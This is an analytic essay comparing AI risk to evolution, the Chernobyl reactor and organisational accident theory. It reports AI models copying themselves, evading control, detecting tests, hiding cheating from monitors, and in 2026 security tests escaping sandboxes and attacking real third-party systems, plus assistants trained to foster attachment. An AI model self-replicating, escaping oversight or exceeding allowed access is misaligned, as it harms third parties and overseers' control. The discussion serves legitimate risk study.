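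This is a form of self-preservation in Hendrycks's sense, but the assistant doesn't have to want to survive. Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model has no stake in its own survival, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. In this market, its spread would depend on how it treats people, even if it didn't care whether it spread. But the trait would most likely persist because developers notice that users' attachment is profitable and train for it. Boudry compares AI built to hold people's attention to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made as addictive as they could. Users may be no better off when developers train for the trait deliberately, but regulators know whom to hold responsible.

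### When nobody controls the copying

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money over many generations. Selection would then be blind, and Boudry and Friederich would expect it to produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", after animals that escape from human control. It could happen through an accidental release, or because someone deliberately set up such a contest. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry says that the work brought his and Friederich's views closer together. Boudry came to take evolutionary dangers more seriously, while Friederich now worries less about them but still fears other kinds of AI disaster.

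Müller and colleagues think feral AI is closer than this suggests. Farmers selected animals for milk, fur and size, which made them no better at escaping, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. Boudry answers that people have improved chess programs for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so this is weak evidence about agents that can write code and use the internet.

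Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect attempts to control AI will select for systems that evade control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Imagine 990 ordinary rogue copies of an AI and 10 that hide well. Each search destroys 90 percent of the ordinary copies but only 10 percent of the hidden ones. The numbers left are

99 ordinary and 9 hidden after one search

10 ordinary and 8 hidden after two

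1 ordinary and 7 hidden after three

The searches have destroyed more than 99 percent of the copies, but if the survivors multiply, the same kind of search will hardly affect them.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they broke into computers and copied themselves there. A reader of Boudry's later essay raised a real incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Müller and colleagues say the copying is not yet evolution, and neither is the break-in, because evolution takes many generations of varied copies. But these cases do show that human control over copying, which the case for domestication depends on, can fail.

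A feral AI would not become selfish overnight. As another reader pointed out, feral dogs remain friendlier than wolves because people bred their ancestors, and AI has no wild ancestors at all. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds something similar in a mathematical model: how well aligned AI systems are shortly after human control ends may be very different from what selection eventually sustains. The delay depends on how rare the selfish variants are and how big an advantage they have. If one copy in a million is selfish and leaves 1 percent more copies than the rest, the selfish kind becomes the majority after *n* generations, where

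1.01ⁿ ≈ 1,000,000, so *n* ≈ 1,390

With one generation a day, this takes almost four years. With one every ten minutes, it takes less than ten days.

AI systems could adapt faster if they passed on what they had learned or chose their own improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that each speeds up adaptation in its model, provided the systems learn well enough. Boudry and Friederich note that an AI that planned its own evolution would no longer be subject to blind selection. They see no particular reason to expect such an AI to be selfish, but people would still have lost control of the process.

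Boudry doubts that even feral AI would end the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The parasite comparison is less reassuring than the arms race, because a sufficiently capable AI might not need people the way a parasite usually needs a living host. Boudry still supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators would first need a reproducible way to measure when a system has become able to evolve, and would have to examine both the model and the whole system around it.

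## The Chernobyl reactor as a model of a runaway process

Rogue copies of an AI would spread because each copy makes more copies. A nuclear chain reaction grows the same way, but each generation lasts about a thousandth of a second. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could get out of control much as the Chernobyl reactor did. Physicists understand how a reactor runs away, so researchers can identify the exact conditions the process requires and look for the same conditions in AI.

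### How a chain reaction grows

A uranium-235 nucleus usually splits when it absorbs a neutron. This fission releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons escape, other materials absorb some, and the rest cause further fissions. The neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is 0.9, 1,000 fissions lead to 900 more, then 810, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the same 1,000 lead to 1,100, then 1,210, and the reaction grows. If *k* is exactly 1, the power stays constant, and physicists call the reactor critical.

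Uranium below this threshold can still amplify neutrons from another source. If the source supplies *N* neutrons in each generation, the total settles at

*N*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *N* / (1 − *k*)

which is twice the source when *k* is 0.5, ten times when it is 0.9 and a hundred times when it is 0.99. Physicists can therefore tell how close they are to the threshold by how strongly a pile of uranium amplifies. Fermi's team took measurements of this kind as it stacked the layers of Chicago Pile-1.

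The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes what happened when the team crossed the threshold on 2 December 1942. Fermi ordered a control rod, a wooden plank covered with neutron-absorbing cadmium, to come out another twelve inches, and announced in advance that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing. The multiplication factor was now 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, which makes 14 doublings:

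2¹⁴ = 16,384

Fermi then shut the pile down.

Two minutes is a surprisingly long time. At a factor of 1.0006 the reaction doubles in about 1,155 generations, and if each lasted a thousandth of a second, this would take only 1.2 seconds. The reaction was slower because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium-235 arrive late. Most neutrons are prompt, which means that they fly out at the moment of fission. The delayed ones come from fragments of the split nucleus, on average about 13 seconds afterwards. The average time from one generation to the next is therefore

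0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds

and 1,155 generations take about 99 seconds, which is close to what Fermi's team saw. A tiny minority of late neutrons slows the whole reaction almost a hundredfold and gives people time to move the control rods.

They have this time only while the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. Prompt criticality is the point past which it grows without waiting for them. The prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone when 0.9935 × *k* reaches 1, so *k* is then about 1.0065. Beyond that point,

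growth time = neutron lifetime / excess

The growth time is how long the power takes to rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the excess is the amount by which the multiplication factor for prompt neutrons alone exceeds 1. With a neutron lifetime of one millisecond and an excess of 0.5 percent, the growth time is 0.001/0.005 = 0.2 seconds, so the power rises about 150-fold every second. In Fermi's reactor, where *k* was roughly one percent lower, the power doubled every two minutes.

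Fermi knew about delayed neutrons and went less than a tenth of the way to prompt criticality. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that he could still have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would do nothing. If a similar effect had pushed the neutron multiplication factor of Fermi's pile from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone could insert more cadmium, part of Chicago might still be off limits. Fermi also avoided many complications by running the pile at very low power, which commercial reactors cannot do.

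### Why boiling water raised the power

In a commercial reactor, *k* changes with the reactor's power, and stability depends largely on whether a rise in power raises or lowers *k*. In most water-cooled reactors, the water carries away heat and also slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission. If the power rises and more of the water boils, fewer neutrons slow down, so *k* falls and the power falls with it.

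The Soviet RBMK reactors at Chernobyl used graphite to slow neutrons. As the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains, steam bubbles, or voids, in the cooling water let through neutrons that denser water would have absorbed. More boiling could therefore raise the power, which caused more boiling. Engineers say such a reactor has a positive void coefficient.

The coefficient was not always positive. Safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency give figures in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), usually known as INSAG-7. Boiling away all the water would have lowered *k* by about 1.3 percent with fresh fuel, but raised it by 2 to 2.5 percent once the reactor had settled into normal refuelling. That increase is four to five times the margin that delayed neutrons provide, which is nearer 0.5 percent in partly used fuel because plutonium has built up. The design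 documents nevertheless gave the coefficient as negative in both conditions. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident* also found that water density had the most critical effect in this type of reactor. Hot graphite raised *k* too, but played no significant role in the accident.

### The night of 26 April 1986

The crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor wanted to test a precaution against power cuts. The pumps that cooled the core needed electricity, and the emergency diesel generators took time to start. Engineers hoped that a turbine, still spinning after its steam was cut off, could power the pumps until the generators started.

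At full power the reactor produced 3,200 megawatts of heat. The crew began reducing power soon after 1:00 a.m. on 25 April and reached half power before 4:00. At 2:00 p.m. the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the crew to postpone further reductions, and the reactor stayed at half power until 11:10 that night.

All this time the reactor was accumulating xenon-135, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours, and neutrons in the core destroy the xenon. When a reactor's power drops, there are fewer neutrons to destroy the xenon, but the iodine made earlier keeps producing it. The xenon then suppresses the reaction for hours.

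At 00:28 on 26 April, as an engineer switched from one automatic control system to another, the power fell to 30 megawatts, about 1 percent of the maximum. The safety advisers called this an operator's error in 1986, but INSAG-7 does not settle the cause. To counteract the xenon and raise the power, the operators pulled out more control rods. By 01:03 they had reached 200 megawatts. They had planned to run the test at 700 but went ahead anyway.

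Almost all of the 211 rods were now out. The operating rules required enough absorber in the core to equal at least 15 rods, and a calculation after the accident put the real figure at eight. The operators probably did not know this, because the computer that calculated the figure was some 50 metres from their desk and took 10 to 15 minutes for each result. They also thought the rule was meant to keep the power even across the core. Nobody had told them that pulling out rods made the void coefficient more positive.

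The operators then switched on the last two of the eight main pumps. Water was entering the core only about 3 °C below its boiling point, and the core still contained little steam, so even a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam.

At 01:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed down with the turbine, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 percent. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, which sends all the control rods into the core.

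The rods made things worse at first. Each had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbs neutrons. When the rod was fully out, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out this water, which had been absorbing neutrons, so *k* rose in the lower part of the core. The core was seven metres high and had a band of xenon across its middle, so its upper and lower halves behaved almost like separate reactors. The reaction ran away in the lower half while the absorbing parts of the rods were entering the upper half.

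Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms showed that the power was already above 530 megawatts and rising fast. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in. According to later calculations, the power increased by a factor of several tens in about five seconds. Fuel broke up and burst the tubes around it, water flashed to steam throughout the core, and because of the positive void coefficient, the steam drove the power higher still. The pressure forced up the reactor's lid, which weighed at least 1,000 tonnes, jamming the rods about halfway down. A steam explosion followed, and then a second explosion that threw out fuel and burning-hot graphite.

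INSAG-7 says that nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes two views, one that slowing pumps and slightly warmer water set off boiling at the bottom of the core, and the other that the control rods started the surge. Hecla, in *Chernobyl Trip Report*, a lecture at MIT, says that the operators pressed the shutdown button because they had noticed the power climbing. A Soviet commission, whose findings INSAG-7 reprints, found no such rise in the records and could not establish why anyone pressed the button. The commission's version seems more reliable, since Hecla also gives the delay as six hours when the log shows nine. But the records have gaps, because the computer system that kept them restarted three times in the last hour and tracked only nine of the rods.

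INSAG-7 concludes that the control rods were probably the decisive cause of the accident, but that this hardly matters because a failed pump or a burst tube could have destroyed the reactor in much the same way. This is relevant to AI because it suggests that people can sometimes recognise an unstable system without knowing what will trigger its failure.

### Four features and their counterparts in AI

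Yudkowsky and Soares apply four features of reactors to AI: speed, a narrow margin for error, self-amplification, and complications that appear only under certain conditions. None of these can support a forecast until someone identifies its counterpart in AI.

| Feature | At Chernobyl | Counterpart in AI | Has anyone measured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A surge within 3 seconds, rods that needed 18 | Time an AI needs to do great harm, against the time people need to stop it | Not for a superintelligence |
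| Narrow margin | About 0.5 percent in *k* | The gap between a useful AI and an uncontrollable one | No, and it has no agreed unit |
| Self-amplification | Power made steam, and steam raised the power | AI that helps to build better AI | In part |
| Complications | Xenon, graphite on the rods, a core in two halves | Behaviour that appears only in abler models or untested conditions | Single cases only |

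The example of delayed neutrons suggests that the pace of AI development may depend on its slowest steps. More than 99 percent of the neutrons in Fermi's pile were prompt, yet the few delayed ones set the pace of the reaction. In AI development, the slow steps include making chips, running long experiments and waiting for a person to approve something. The usual argument for speed, as Kraus reports it, is that machines could in principle think thousands of times faster than people because the switches in a computer chip flip far faster than neurons fire. Even so, progress might still have to wait for the slow steps. The closest thing to prompt criticality would be the point at which AI could keep improving without waiting for any of them. Researchers could look for this point by finding out which slow steps progress can do without. Nobody has yet shown that it exists or where it would lie.

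The narrow margin is the hardest feature to apply to AI. In Kraus's summary, the claim is that relatively small changes might let a superintelligence break free from containment. In a reactor, "small" refers to *k*, which has an exact definition and which physicists can infer from their instruments, but AI has no comparable quantity. A tenfold increase in computing power is one step on a logarithmic scale and a 900 percent increase on a linear one, so whether the margin looks narrow depends on the choice of scale.

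Self-amplification is the only one of the four for which researchers have useful numbers. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. A pile of uranium doubles the neutrons from its source when its multiplication factor, *k*, is only 0.5. If human researchers are the source, and each unit of progress enables AI to contribute *k* further units, then a doubled pace also means a *k* of 0.5, not 2, and a tripled pace means 0.67. In a reactor, both would be far below the threshold. This is only a rough guide, because *k* would change as AI improved, and it could change quickly. The speed-up is good evidence that self-amplification is happening, but not that it is about to run away.

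The point about complications carries over to AI most easily because it is a modest claim. For example, some models can detect when someone is testing them. In another case, Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning. This resembles the graphite on the control rods, because pressure against signs of cheating made the cheating harder to see. These cases show that AI has complications of this kind, but not how many remain or how serious they are.

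### A threshold nobody can calculate

Adler points out that nuclear scientists know the multiplication factor at which a reaction grows out of control, while nobody knows where the equivalent line is for AI. Both sides in the debate accept this but draw opposite conclusions from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that not knowing where the threshold for a runaway process lies makes AI more dangerous. Their supplement imagines people stacking warm bricks of uranium without Fermi's understanding of chain reactions. One of them, Simplicio, sees no reason to stop, since scientists can't agree on where the danger begins. Salviati answers that this disagreement is a reason to stop. He says the way the bricks warm one another is typical of a process that can run away, and if nobody can calculate the threshold, nobody knows which brick will cross it. Simplicio also argues that every such process eventually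 reaches a limit. Salviati replies that a bullet's speed has a limit too, so having a limit doesn't make a process safe.

*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, another part of the supplement, lists more ways in which AI is the harder problem. Engineers can work out roughly how powerful a nuclear weapon will be before they build it, and nuclear weapons don't improve themselves or make plans. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI has an advantage over reactors in how much people could control its design. Nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but people who fully understood AI could choose a great deal about how it thinks. They add that nobody is close to that understanding, and that the historical analogies "only apply in narrow ways".

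Kraus replies that the list of differences from nuclear weapons is just another analogy. One could answer it by pointing out that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas AI has so far developed mostly from fairly harmless chat assistants. Kraus also finds no clear reason in the book to expect a sharp divide between an AI weak enough to study safely and one so strong that the outcome can't be reversed. *More Was Possible*, another review, published in Asterisk, says that most researchers worried about AI are much less convinced that a single system will rapidly outgrow everyone else. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario the reviewer calls relatively extreme, predicts that several competing AIs will become more capable over a period of years. Transformer's reviewer calls the book's five pages on reactors and Chernobyl "particularly misplaced" and would have preferred more of the growing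 evidence from real AI systems.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of ignorance. Suppose that someone is certain a threshold lies within the next ten steps of AI progress, and thinks it equally likely to be at any of them. The first step then carries a risk of 10 percent. If nine steps pass safely, the tenth is sure to be fatal. Now suppose that someone else gives only a 20 percent chance to there being a threshold in those ten steps at all. For this person the first step carries a risk of 2 percent, and after nine safe steps the risk of the tenth is

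(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4 percent

Salviati's advice suits the first person, who knows that the threshold is there and so can't be reassured by past success. The second person may also want to stop, since a 2 percent risk is high if everyone could die, but that reason depends on the stakes and has little to do with reactor physics. Salviati could be confident because a self-heating pile is strong evidence of a process in which each event triggers others of the same kind. AI research does feed on itself to some degree, but it may also get harder as it advances, in which case it need not have a critical point.

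The contrast between calculable reactors and incalculable AI also fits Chicago better than Chernobyl. Soviet physicists understood prompt criticality, but the operators could not tell how close they were to it, because their computer was minutes behind and they had no working instruments inside the core at such low power. Even later calculations were very uncertain. In one study cited by the Soviet commission, power rose either 31-fold or 64-fold after 6.5 seconds, depending on changes of up to 20 percent in the assumed starting distribution of power. So a precise law is not enough for safety, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about a field that has no such law. But it also means that Chernobyl is a poor example of a danger that people understood in advance.

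### Reactors that pass prompt criticality safely

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a reactor that goes 0.65 percent too far explodes. This is true of some reactors, but others go past prompt criticality on purpose, many times a year, without harm. The best-known are the TRIGA research reactors, which General Atomics developed in the 1950s and many universities have used. To produce a pulse, the operator uses compressed air to fire a control rod out of the core. The power rises from less than a kilowatt to around a thousand megawatts and falls again within a fraction of a second.

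No one could stop the pulse by hand. It stops because of the hydrogen in the fuel, which slows neutrons and so makes them more likely to cause fission. As the fuel heats up, the hydrogen atoms vibrate harder and slow the neutrons less well, so fewer of them cause fission. This happens as soon as the fuel gets hot, because the hydrogen is inside the fuel and the heat doesn't have to pass into the water first.

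Let *x* be the excess past prompt criticality and *T* the rise in the fuel's temperature. If each degree lowers the multiplication factor by 0.01 percent, and the pulse begins with an excess of 0.5 percent, as in the earlier example, then

*x* = 0.5 − 0.01*T* (in percent)

Once the fuel has warmed by 50 degrees, the excess is gone and the power stops rising. Fissions continue while the power falls, and in the simplest model they heat the fuel by another 50 degrees. The pulse then ends, leaving the fuel about 100 degrees hotter and undamaged.

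If each degree of heating instead raises the multiplication factor by the same amount, the excess doubles to 1 percent after 50 degrees. The power is then growing twice as fast, and each further degree speeds it up more. The two reactors began with the same excess, and their outcomes differed because heat lowered the multiplication factor in one and raised it in the other.

Engineers can often choose the sign of a feedback effect, or at least weaken a harmful one. Kubarev (1993) describes how they installed 80 fixed neutron absorbers in the remaining RBMK reactors to reduce the void coefficient, and modified the control rods. INSAG-7 adds that engineers switched these reactors to more highly enriched fuel for the same purpose.

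Nobody knows whether the net feedback on AI progress is positive or negative. AI's growing share of AI research and the investment that better AI attracts both speed up progress. Harder discoveries and scarce computing power slow it down, and a frightening incident could lead governments to intervene. Anyone who uses Chernobyl as a forecast for AI is assuming that the accelerating effects will be stronger. Using the TRIGA reactor instead would mean assuming the opposite, with no better evidence.

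Negative feedback also has to act early enough. A TRIGA pulse grows about a millionfold before it stops, and it is harmless only because the designers made sure the fuel could withstand the heat. The reaction at Chernobyl also stopped by itself, but only after the explosion had torn the core apart. Similarly, AI progress that slows itself down might not level off until it is far beyond human ability, as Salviati's remark about the bullet implies. People would have reason to be reassured only if they knew both that it would stop and how far it would go first.

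## Organisational failure and accidents in complex systems

The physics of the Chernobyl reactor explains how it went out of control, but why the operators knew so little about its faults, and why they went on with a test that had already gone wrong, are questions about organisations. Since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, sociologists and engineers have disagreed about whether good management can prevent disasters in very complicated technology. The dispute matters for AI because it concerns disasters that could happen even if a machine had no goals of its own.

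### Perrow's chart

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents normal because the system's structure makes them inevitable, not because they are frequent. They are inevitable only in systems that combine two properties.

The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with *n* parts has

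*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs of parts, which is 45 for ten parts and 499,500 for a thousand. Most pairs never cause trouble, but nobody can check them all.

The other property is tight coupling, meaning there is little slack between steps, so trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled. If a professor falls ill, the other courses carry on and the department has weeks to find a replacement. In a chemical plant, a blocked pipe can affect the next tank within seconds. Perrow charted technologies by both properties.

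| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | dams, railways | nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| Loose coupling | assembly lines, post offices | universities, research firms |

Perrow thought that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling has to be managed in contradictory ways. Its operators must be free to investigate and improvise because the interactions are complex, but they must also carry out drills at once and without argument because the coupling is tight. More safety devices may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

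### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main example began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed, and a tag hanging from the control panel covered a light that would have shown this. As the reactor heated up, a relief valve opened to let out pressure and then stuck open. A light on the panel suggested that it had closed, but the light showed only that the command to close had been sent.

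Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators' instruments showed plenty of water in the tank that regulated the pressure, and their training had taught them to fear overfilling it, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. Perrow argued that their decision, which looks like a blunder in hindsight, was reasonable given what their instruments showed.

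That exact combination of faults was very improbable, but a large plant offers a great many combinations. A thousand parts make about 166 million groups of three. If each group had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of failing together dangerously, the plant could expect

166 million / 1 billion ≈ 0.17 accidents a year

or one every six years. The numbers are invented, but they show how people can be right to dismiss each particular accident as nearly impossible and still be wrong to feel safe.

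### Organisations that seldom fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. On the aircraft carriers they visited, planes landed about once a minute on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the crew were very young and would soon be replaced. The researchers found that the crews had partly solved the problem Perrow considered insoluble. In quiet periods orders came down the ranks, but when the pace picked up, authority passed to whoever knew most about the task at hand. Even the most junior sailor could stop a landing. Air traffic controllers behaved similarly. When one controller's screen was filling up, colleagues would gather behind to watch for anything that person missed.

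These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, also made it safe to admit mistakes. In a story often told about the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew diverted airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool, and the next day the officers held a ceremony to commend the sailor.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with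 flashing lights. Sagan found so many such cases that he mostly sided with Perrow, yet no accident had led to a nuclear detonation, which a supporter of the other theory could count as a success.

### Leveson's objections to both

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software registered a jolt from its unfolding legs as touchdown and switched off the engines. The sensors had correctly detected the jolt and the software had followed its instructions, so more reliable parts would not have prevented the crash.

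Leveson and three colleagues published a longer criticism in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They object that Perrow treats complexity and coupling as fixed features of a technology, although engineers can often change them. Air traffic control, for example, is safe partly because its designers keep aircraft far apart, so a delay to one need not endanger the next. They also object that researchers who praise aircraft carriers and control towers have chosen systems with more slack than Perrow had in mind. A carrier in peacetime can stop flying, as the *Carl Vinson* did when a tool was lost, but other organisations can't always pause their work so easily.

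Leveson treats safety as a control problem. Regulators, managers and operators each have to keep the level below them within safe limits, which requires accurate information from that level. An accident investigator who takes this view asks why the controls were inadequate as well as which part broke.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable sooner or later is hard to test as it stands. If a plant has any constant chance *p* of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

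1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which approaches certainty as *n* grows, however small *p* is. For a world with 400 reactors, a *p* of one in 1,000 means an accident every two and a half years, and a *p* of one in 100,000 means one every 250 years. Both values make an accident inevitable, but only one would be a good reason to shut the reactors. The useful question is how much managers and designers can change *p*.

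The best evidence would come from organisations that run the same technology differently. In March 2011 the same tsunami struck two Japanese nuclear plants, Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake's epicentre, but its owner had built it on higher ground after an executive insisted on extra protection against tsunamis. It shut down safely, while three of Fukushima's reactors melted down. The comparison shows that organisations matter, but it is an imperfect test of Perrow's theory because the cause was a huge wave rather than a subtle interaction between parts.

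Civil aviation is harder for Perrow to explain. He classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet fatal accidents per flight have fallen more than tenfold since the 1970s. Airlines have had millions of flights a year to learn from, an advantage the nuclear industry lacks. The strong version of Perrow's theory, in which management makes little difference, therefore looks wrong, though it remains plausible that nobody can foresee every dangerous combination of failures.

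### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

INSAG-7 recounts that physicists discovered the fault in Chernobyl's control rods in 1983, three years before the accident, while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer's organisation told the other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never imposed the restrictions, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

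*Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (Hinderstein, 2026) reports that small technical communities knew the reactors were unstable at low power, but the Soviet authorities, who had promoted the design as safe and economical, kept this from the public and the operators. Because the operators did not know this, they did exactly the wrong thing during the test.

The operators also made a bad decision of their own. When they could get the reactor to only 200 megawatts, well below the planned power, they changed the plan on the spot and carried on instead of stopping to have someone analyse the new conditions. INSAG-7 says a crew should halt a test that isn't going as planned until somebody has worked out what the change involves. This is its reply to some people who have defended the operators because no standing rule forbade running at 200 megawatts.

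In 1986 the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group relied on what Soviet officials told it and blamed the operators heavily. Its 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactors' design and to poor communication between the people who built, ran and regulated them. INSAG-7 called what had been missing "safety culture", meaning the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation puts safety first.

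Chernobyl resembles what Perrow called a normal accident in some ways, since xenon, control rods, pumps and a slow computer combined within minutes. But Perrow's theory is about interactions that nobody understands in time, and people in the Soviet nuclear industry had understood this one for three years before the accident. A warning that reached the control room could have made a great difference.

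### Challenger and the night before the launch

Engineers also warned about the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged some of the rings on earlier flights. On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 12 °C, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers objected, a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company withdrew its advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

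The engineers had a better case than they managed to present. The discussion that night centred on the seven flights with damaged rings, some of which had taken off in warm weather, so cold did not stand out as the cause. A presidential commission later included the undamaged flights. All four flights launched at 17 °C or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 launched at 19 °C or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

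(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.3 percent

The joint also had a second ring in case the first failed. Backups like this reassure people more than they should when one cause can disable both. If each ring fails once in 100 launches, independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000. Now let the rings fail only in cold weather, on 5 percent of launches, with a chance of 20 percent each. Each ring still fails once in 100 launches, but both fail on

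0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 percent

of launches, or once in 500.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA gradually came to accept the damage, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. The first damaged ring worried people, but the shuttle came home, so they accepted similar damage the next time and slightly worse damage after that, and nobody had to break a rule to do so. Perrow did not consider Challenger a normal accident. He attributed it to managers who used their power to overrule engineers.

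### Disaster without malice or a race

Hendrycks and his co-authors draw on Chernobyl and Challenger to argue that AI could cause a disaster even if nobody meant harm or raced to be first. They worry in part that an accident could spread, because anyone who obtains a dangerous model can copy it.

They also describe a small accident at OpenAI, where researchers tidying up some code mistakenly reversed the sign of the reward for a model that was supposed to write pleasant text. Training then favoured whatever the human raters liked least, and by morning the model was producing sexually explicit and hateful text. The training process had worked correctly but with the wrong reward, which is the kind of failure that Leveson says reliability can't prevent.

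The argument succeeds as a claim about what is possible, but Challenger was not free of competition. The race with the Soviet Union had faded by 1986, but NASA had promised a rapidly growing number of flights and was competing with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch satellites. Pressure to keep to a schedule can also come from inside an organisation. The argument also doesn't establish how often careful organisations have disasters. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend the habits of high-reliability organisations, such as studying near misses, but don't promise that these habits will be enough.

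### Where AI belongs on the chart

Matthijs Maas placed AI on Perrow's chart in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). He argued that even AI with a narrow purpose often runs inside opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, so errors can cascade quickly and are hard to detect in time. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Federico Bianchi, Amanda Cercas Curry and Dirk Hovy argue that AI systems are already complex and will become tightly coupled as different algorithms interact directly, so a normal accident is only a matter of time.

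In August 2012, for example, the American firm Knight Capital updated its automated trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new program activated an old one, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

But an AI's position on the chart depends on what it is connected to. A model that drafts letters for a person to read is loosely coupled to everything else, because the letters can wait. The same model would be tightly coupled if it could send thousands of orders a second to a stock exchange. Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy accordingly assess particular applications in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), using a framework that draws on both Perrow and the research on high reliability. This seems better than assigning all AI to a single point on the chart.

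### The 2026 break-ins as an accident

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases that Anthropic found by searching 141,006 test runs. Anthropic later found a fourth. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

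Other small faults combined with that one. Irregular had invented a company for one exercise, and its name matched a real company's web domain. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular normally checks for such matches and attributed the lapse to "human oversight". The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. In another exercise, the target machine switched itself off after 24 hours, as configured, and the model searched for it and attacked third parties' systems instead.

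That model also had no approved way to give up. In their September 2026 assessment, researchers at Anthropic replayed the episode with a command that let the model end a task it could not complete. It used the command every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. The original episode fits the pattern Perrow described. An automatic shutdown and an exercise with no exit are each harmless alone, but together with an open connection they sent a capable hacking program onto the internet.

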